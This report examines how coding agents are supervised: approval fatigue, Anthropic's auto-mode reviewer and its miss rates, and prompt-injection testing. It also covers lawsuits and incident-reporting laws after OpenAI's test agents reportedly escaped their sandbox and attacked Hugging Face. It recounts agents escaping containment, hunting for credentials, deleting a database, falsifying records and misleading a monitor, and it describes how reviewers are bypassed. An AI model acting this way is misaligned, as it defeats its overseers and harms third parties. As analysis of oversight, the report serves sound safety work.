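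A rate like this also counts only the intrusions that someone finds. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, but Anthropic learned only in July, when it searched its records, that its model was responsible. It took until August to find the January intrusion. A business that runs agents without keeping such records could not check for past intrusions this way.

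## Human approval and automatic review of coding agents

In the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, agents ran thousands of commands that nobody had individually approved. Coding agents used at work have usually shown a permission prompt before each action, so that the user can approve or refuse it. During 2026, companies began giving that decision to a second AI model.

### Why people approve prompts without reading them

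Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The agent may need to run the test, install a missing library, edit two files and run the test again, and each step may prompt the developer for approval. To answer properly, they have to stop their own work, understand the command, predict what it will change and decide whether the task calls for it. Because the answer is nearly always yes, reading the prompts seems like a waste of time. After a few dozen, many people click before they read, which is the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

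Approval prompts don't help users much. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a command to run a set-up script looks routine, but the danger depends on what is in the script.

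Users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because someone who read every prompt would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the commands were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

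*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Careful code review can't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command that reads a password, for example, leaves no trace in the finished code.

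Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so it can't show why the better-informed developers were less careful, though they may have seen more approval prompts.

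Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A tired developer who approves the same kind of command 20 times may not want the agent to run it without asking from then on.

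### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions behind them. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

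The longest turns also grew longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from just under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026, then fell slightly. The median changed very little, staying at about 45 seconds.

People may supervise agents less as they get used to them. They stop approving actions, leave the agent alone for longer and interrupt fewer than one turn in ten. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users supervise differently. A new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user watches the agent work and interrupts when something goes wrong.

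The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's reading, but users' reasons for interrupting weaken that support. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and other users stopped it because they had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. These users were checking whether the work was going well, which is different from watching for dangerous commands. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering.

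Interrupting an agent is also a poor defence against fast damage, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Watching and interrupting may work better than approving each edit when the mistake is slow, such as an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program.

Later data from another company are more consistent with a decline in supervision. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found that the longest 0.1% of sessions ran for more than an hour and that more than 80% of long turns involved little supervision.

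Anthropic advised policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action, which it said would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and benefits when people let them run for longer, but Wu and colleagues' survey supports the same conclusion, since a law that requires someone to click a button can't easily make them think before clicking.

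### How automatic review works

Anthropic introduced its version of automatic review, auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August. OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code have similar features. Anthropic describes how auto mode handles an action:

1. The agent proposes an action. If it only reads files or edits them inside the project, it usually runs without review.
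2. For most other actions, such as shell commands, the reviewing model gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick check flags the action, the model looks at it again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

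The reviewer sees what the user wrote and the commands the agent proposes, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into approving a command. That would probably have helped with Mythos 5, whose written claim that the internet was simulated misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Withholding the results prevents the reviewer from reading instructions hidden in a web page or file. A separate screen checks that material for prompt injection before the agent reads it.

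Auto mode is supposed to block an agent from searching through files for another password or token after an access error. The agent at PocketOS did much the same kind of search before the deletion.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees. The full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic then tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17%. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

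The quick check alone missed 6.6% of those actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second check removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because a reviewer that keeps interrupting legitimate work would drive people back to running agents without any checks.

### The experiment with a planted command

In August, Anthropic published a comparison between auto mode and people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

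Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding human approval to auto mode would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, only six more than auto mode alone. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

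This is strong evidence that people click through prompts, but the exact figure may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers used an environment built for the study that contained none of their own code or customers' data, so some may have reasonably thought nothing there was worth protecting. An engineer connected to a live database has more to lose, but also works under more deadline pressure.

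Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate in the earlier test suggests that auto mode is far from blocking everything, but that test used an earlier version and different data.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and reported there that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. The gap is so large that this interest is unlikely to explain the whole result. The choice of commands could still greatly affect the result, and Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used or what they were.

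Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions. At the rates in the experiment, people would let through 864 and auto mode 110. If agents attempted about eight times as many dangerous actions under auto mode (864 ÷ 110 ≈ 7.9), as many would get through as under human approval. With the 17% miss rate from the earlier test, the same would happen at about five times as many attempts (864 ÷ 170 ≈ 5.1).

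A 25% rise in output would be far below that. But a team that no longer has to answer approval prompts can run ten agents overnight instead of one during the day, and can give them riskier work. A company could therefore adopt a much better reviewer and end up with more damage. This is not a reason to go back to prompts, because auto mode would still stop more harmful actions than people would at the same volume.

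The comparison with people understates the benefit of auto mode for the quarter of sessions that already start with prompts off. Nobody reviews actions in those sessions in advance, so all 1,000 would get through. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, makes this point and also argues that approval of each action has never been a reliable main defence.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

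### No successes in 720 prompt-injection attempts

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether outsiders could take over the agent, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios tried ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking private data or sending money to a fraudster. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

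Seeing no successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at the usual 95% level. This assumes that each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding. The chance of seeing no successes would then be (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.4%.

However, ten attempts at the same scenario are not fully independent. If a model recognises a fake invoice the first time, it will probably recognise it the other nine times. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper limit is about ten times as high, roughly 4%. The real limit for attacks of this kind is between the two and depends on how much the models' responses varied between attempts.

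The test also reveals little about auto mode, because attacks on the newest Claude models rarely succeeded even without automatic review. The average success rate was 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts if all three models faced the full set. The effect of automatic review is easier to see in the rival product, Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of about 70%.

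Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Real attackers can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the model and reviewer they are targeting. Anthropic did a small version of this with Apollo Research, which built synthetic attacks, told Anthropic which ones got through, and then tested again with attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the share that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

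### Why Simon Willison prefers to limit access

When auto mode came out in March, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based defences are unpredictable by nature. A model that blocks an attack one day may allow a slightly reworded version the next. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on file and network access.

He also noticed that auto mode's default rules let an agent install any package already listed in a project's files. That same morning, attackers had tampered with a package called LiteLLM. According to Resilient Cyber, people downloaded the compromised versions nearly 47,000 times in 46 minutes. A reviewer given only a normal installation command cannot detect that the package has changed.

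In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything. But he noted that it would still have let through 11% of the planted commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He also described a hypothetical attack in which a package's instructions tell developers to fetch some files with a second program before running the tests, and that program steals data. The agent would only be following what look like ordinary instructions, and Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it.

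Within three weeks, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got past auto mode with an attack that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. Willison also reported that in a few runs, auto mode blocked Claude's own attempt to stop the malicious program. A reader pointed out that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed a hidden instruction, and Willison agreed. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the result of zero in 720, which covered a different kind of attack, but it weakens the case for treating that result as a measure of the product's safety.

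Willison instead proposes least privilege, enforced by a sandbox, with the user's credentials kept out of the agent's reach. The main advantage is that people can check these restrictions in advance. An agent can't send data through a connection that doesn't exist, however an attacker words the request. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) similarly distinguishes an instruction in a project file, which it calls a preference, from a sandbox, which is a boundary that the operating system enforces.

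But fixed limits take effort to maintain, and Anthropic notes that any task that needs the network breaks a sandbox's isolation. A sandbox also can't separate good uses of a permission from bad ones, so an agent allowed to delete a project's old branches could also delete a colleague's. Automatic review is most useful for judging how an agent uses its permissions, although independent tests have found it weakest there.

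### Reviewers with the same blind spots as the agent

Researchers usually score a reviewer on dangerous actions they chose themselves. In real use, the reviewer sees only the dangerous actions that the agent proposes. The agent has already rejected many of the obvious ones, so those that remain are disproportionately ones that look acceptable to an AI model.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous actions an agent might take, 900 obvious and 100 subtle. The reviewer blocks 98% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so in a test on all 1,000 it would block 892, or 89%. Now suppose the agent avoids every obvious action but proposes 80 of the subtle ones. The reviewer blocks only 8 of them, or 10%, despite scoring 89% on the test.

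The reviewer and the agent may be the same model, as in Qwen Code's default arrangement, or models that the same company trained in similar ways. But even two entirely different reviewers can miss the same problems. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937) but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If people's mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

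The agent and the reviewer can also both be missing the same information. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared system when the request didn't make clear which ones. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. This result is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues placed forbidden targets right next to permitted ones, where mistakes are most likely.

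Part of the problem was that 37% of all actions never reached the reviewer. When an agent couldn't find the command for deleting an item, it sometimes instead edited the file that listed the items, and auto mode allows edits inside a project without review. Of the actions that did reach it, the reviewer missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. Each product reviewed its own agent's actions, so the table does not rank them:

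| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reliably help. For Codex and Qwen Code, the stronger reviewer missed at least as many out-of-scope actions. For Claude Code, it missed far fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer when asked for a closer look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

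Incomplete instructions mostly explain these figures. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files from a range of projects without saying to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer, reading the same request, approved. A person with only that request might have approved too, so the figures are a harsh measure of the reviewers' judgement, though a fairer measure of how much protection users get after giving vague instructions.

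When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. The agents improved even more, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the rules stated. But the rules came from the test's answer key, and a real user would have to think of the colleague's files before the agent found them.

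Reviewers still make mistakes when the rules are clear. Codex's reviewer sometimes identified an action as unauthorised but approved it anyway, usually because it rated the damage as small or reversible. Reviewers without access to the results of earlier commands also can't tell whose job an agent is cancelling if the command identifies the job only by number. With the rules stated, reviewers in a common test set-up missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without those results and 4% with them. Anthropic hides the results from its reviewer to protect it from any hostile text they contain (prompt injection), and loses some accuracy by doing so.

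A command can also do damage that neither the user nor the reviewer could predict from reading it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. The first command ran a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code. The second was meant to update a database but also deleted three of its tables. The paper proposes running each command in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. In the second case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the reviewer to block the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part of the update the user needed.

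Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its experiment, people refused dangerous commands more often when they had seen fewer prompts, which suggests reserving prompts for those changes. Even early in a session, though, they approved about 83% of dangerous commands. A prompt stating that a command would delete three database tables would probably work better than one showing only the command.

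## Legal responsibility when no person ordered the attack

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company, so blame can't be assigned in the usual way, by finding the person who intended the hack. California argues that OpenAI is responsible anyway because it ran dangerous models without adequate precautions.

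### California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation. It relies on two laws, neither of which is about hacking.

The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models in secure sandboxes and monitored them closely, while removing safeguards during tests and breaking its own policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, one of those policies was the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities, which called for continuous monitoring. The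 state has to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

The second claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a whole community shares, such as the use of a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This claim looks harder to win. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing it was hazardous. Lead paint had already poisoned children, whereas the July attack did limited damage to a few companies, so Bonta has to rely more on what agents might do next. OpenAI can also reply that it has since cut its most advanced training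 off from the internet.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The complaint also describes those models as unpredictable, which can be consistent with this claim because foreseeability in law usually concerns the general kind of harm. A guard dog's owner who leaves the gate open can foresee that the dog may bite someone, without knowing whom. By the time OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, its agents had reached the internet and taken over an internal system, so a break-in somewhere outside OpenAI was a foreseeable result. It would have been much harder to foresee that about 700 agents would take part.

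The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. This gap supports the state's allegation of secrecy more than its allegation of danger, because "loss of control" can mean anything from cheating on a test to a catastrophe. OpenAI says most of the cases it has identified were low in severity and had little or no impact.

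California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return any money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. The research model behind most of the attack was never on sale, so it may be difficult to say which profits those are. The state also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation:

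- If each of 80 incidents counted once, the penalties would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.
- If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack counted, they would be 17,600 × 2 × $2,500 = $88 million.

The court could also count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of misleading communications it made about pelvic mesh implants.

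OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published. During the investigation before the suit, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. Bonta says the company answered with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it was transparent and responsive, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), a summary of reports by the Guardian and the BBC. Neither outlet had reported a ruling or a formal answer from OpenAI by 17 November.

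In August, before California acted, Iowa led 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later.

### Why hacking laws fit poorly

The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Congress raised the requirement from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986 to avoid punishing people who got into a computer by mistake. Another part of the Act covers people who knowingly send code or commands and intentionally cause damage. Victims can also sue under the Act, but they must prove the same mental state.

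This works well enough when a criminal tells an agent to steal a hotel chain's guest records, because the criminal intends the access and the agent is the means, but it works badly for the July attack. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to break into the test's target machines, not Hugging Face. Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits, and a person who reasoned as they did would be in serious legal trouble. But an AI agent is not a person in law, so prosecutors can't charge it, and its reasoning does not automatically count as OpenAI's. A company normally knows and intends things through its employees, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

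Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had intended the same acts, people would probably call them cyber-espionage, a likely crime under the Act that would lead to an indictment or sanctions. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* thus describes commands that may not be a federal crime without that intent.

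A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI restarted the tests knowing that agents had got out before. That is closer to recklessness, which means knowingly taking a risk, than to intending the result. The federal Act punishes reckless damage, but only when it follows an intentional break-in.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under a different hacking law (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). This California statute also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission causes a computer to be accessed. "Causes to be accessed" describes a developer's role much better than "accesses" does, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. It alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. There is good evidence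 that staff knew in May and June that agents were getting around restrictions, but none so far that anyone knew beforehand that they would attack Hugging Face. The case may therefore depend on how specific the knowledge has to be.

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under this section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". However, the section does not establish that a defendant acted knowingly, and defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. OpenAI could therefore accept responsibility for its agents in general and still argue that it did not knowingly cause this break-in.

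LASST must also explain why it may sue over an attack on somebody else. California's hacking statute lets the owner of the affected computer sue, so LASST brought its claim through the Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours on briefings about the incident instead of on other projects. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted diverted staff time as a loss of this kind when an organisation used it to counter a threat to its mission, provided that the time was not spent on the lawsuit itself.

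LASST wants injunctions and legal fees but no damages. One injunction would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers, or causing access to them, without authorisation. Even if LASST won, OpenAI could still argue after another accident that it had not known what its agents were doing. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### Negligence as the alternative

To prove negligence, an injured party has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused it harm. It does not have to show that anyone intended the harm.

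Under California law, everyone has a duty to use ordinary care to avoid injuring others. A company that runs hacking agents on machines with a possible route to the internet would probably owe this duty to the owners of other computers, but it might not be liable for purely financial losses. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court held that businesses could not recover income lost because of a gas leak that had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face's known costs, such as investigating the attack and replacing credentials, also look mostly financial. It could argue that the attack also harmed its property, because agents took full control of its machines. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the same court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass because they neither damaged a company's computers nor impaired how they worked. Control of a server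 is a far more serious interference, but it is unclear whether it would count as property damage.

A well-known test for breach of duty comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*, or *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping the tests off for another week while staff worked out why agents had taken over Artifactory would have cost $1 million, and that a break-in at an outside company would have cost $20 million. Restarting the tests would then have been careless if the chance of a break-in was above 5%. Agents that had already escaped more than once surely posed a substantial risk of doing so again.

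OpenAI could fairly argue that the message board's hundreds of users were predictable only in hindsight. That argument is a weak defence of the missing monitoring, because OpenAI already used such monitoring for its employees' coding agents.

OpenAI would also benefit less than it might expect from arguing that every major lab has the same problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have known about with working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand ruled that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Anthropic had also monitored its tests too little, which makes OpenAI's conduct more typical but not careful.

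**Causation** may be the easiest element to prove. If OpenAI had not restarted the tests on 7 July, those agents could not have attacked Hugging Face four days later. Other people made the attack easier, including whoever exposed Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and the Modal customer who left a security-testing program open. A jury could assign them part of the blame. OpenAI might argue that the agents' own choices came between its decisions and the harm, as a burglar's choice does when a careless caretaker leaves a door unlocked. But a sandbox for hacking agents is supposed to prevent exactly this kind of escape, and section 1714.46 makes it harder for OpenAI to blame the agents' autonomy.

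Hugging Face has published no figure for its losses and has not sued. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff and that there were structural reasons it had not sued. A company that depends on good relations with AI developers may not want to sue one of the largest.

Negligence therefore describes what went wrong better than the hacking laws do, but the party best placed to sue for it has not done so. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida pleaded negligence against OpenAI in June, though that claim concerns harm the state attributes to ChatGPT. Given this, Bonta's choice of laws makes sense, because they let California seek penalties and court orders without showing that OpenAI intended the attack or that the state itself lost money.

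At the press conference announcing the suit, Bonta rejected the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal). OpenAI has never publicly argued that the agents are to blame. The harder disagreement is over what a careful developer would have done in June and July, when no regulator had set a standard for testing such models.

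### When a developer has to report an intrusion

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds of incident, and the July attack clearly fits none of the first three.

| Reportable incident under SB 53 | Whether the July attack qualifies |
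|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury | No. The attack injured nobody |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident | No. The damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, for want of an injury |
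| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

KQED concluded in July that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. It reasoned that the law covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the law also covers a fourth kind of incident, which involves deceptive behaviour and does not require a victim. The exclusion applies only to this fourth kind, and only to evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

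It is arguable whether SB 53 applied. The agents falsified parts of their records, and the law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision among the things that can make a risk catastrophic. However, the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scoring, not OpenAI's staff. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that the law did not apply, even though it is a law about losing control of AI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but does not think the work is finished.

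From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have covered the July attack more easily. It included cases where a model acted autonomously without a user's request or technical controls failed critically, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's, so the attack would probably raise the same doubts in New York.

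The shorter deadline matters only if the definition applies early enough. If both states had treated the responders' discovery of the message board on 27 June as reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the day after agents broke into Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, leaving 11 days to act before the break-in. But nobody had been harmed by 27 June, so a law that requires reports only after an injury could not have produced a warning at that stage.

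California's reports also go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the public is due to receive only anonymised summaries. KQED contrasts this with the state's data breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose breaches.

### The European duty of human supervision

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can supervise them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign supervision to people with the necessary training and authority.

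These duties under the Act were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Whether Article 14 applies to a software agent depends on what the agent is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally be high-risk, and one that repairs a company's website generally would not, even if both run on the same model and have the same access. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database managed data for car rental firms, so Article 14 would probably not have covered it. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its test to stay in a simulated environment, so the exemption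 would probably have applied if the test had taken place in Europe.

Even where Article 14 applies, a company could provide a stop button and a trained employee but little real supervision. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could refuse commands, yet they approved most of the dangerous ones they saw. The article mentions automation bias, which suggests that its drafters knew about this problem, but people who are aware of the bias can still be influenced by it.

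The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models come closer to covering the July attack. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, and to report serious incidents. But the Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. This leaves a gap much like the one in California.

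In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that security frameworks assume a human adversary, an identifiable operator and a sequential attack. Agents strain all of these assumptions because they can act continuously, in large numbers and with little direction. The paper's main example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. Its 1.5 million agent accounts belonged to about 17,000 people, almost 90 each, and a badly configured database exposed the agents' access tokens and private messages. With so many agents per person, it is difficult to establish who wrote or did what.

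Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to monitor such activity in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American models. They point to a US export-control order that cut off access to two of Anthropic's models, which shows that a decision in Washington can suddenly deprive European defenders of their tools.

The paper appeared on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The attack supports the paper's warning about agents acting in large numbers, but gives less support to its concern about identifying the operator, since OpenAI acknowledged its part within five days of the disclosure. European monitoring might have detected the agents if they had attacked a European company, but only OpenAI could see what was happening on its own computers in June. A duty to investigate and report that activity would have to apply before the agents reached anyone else.

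### What "always in control" leaves undefined

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human supervision, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

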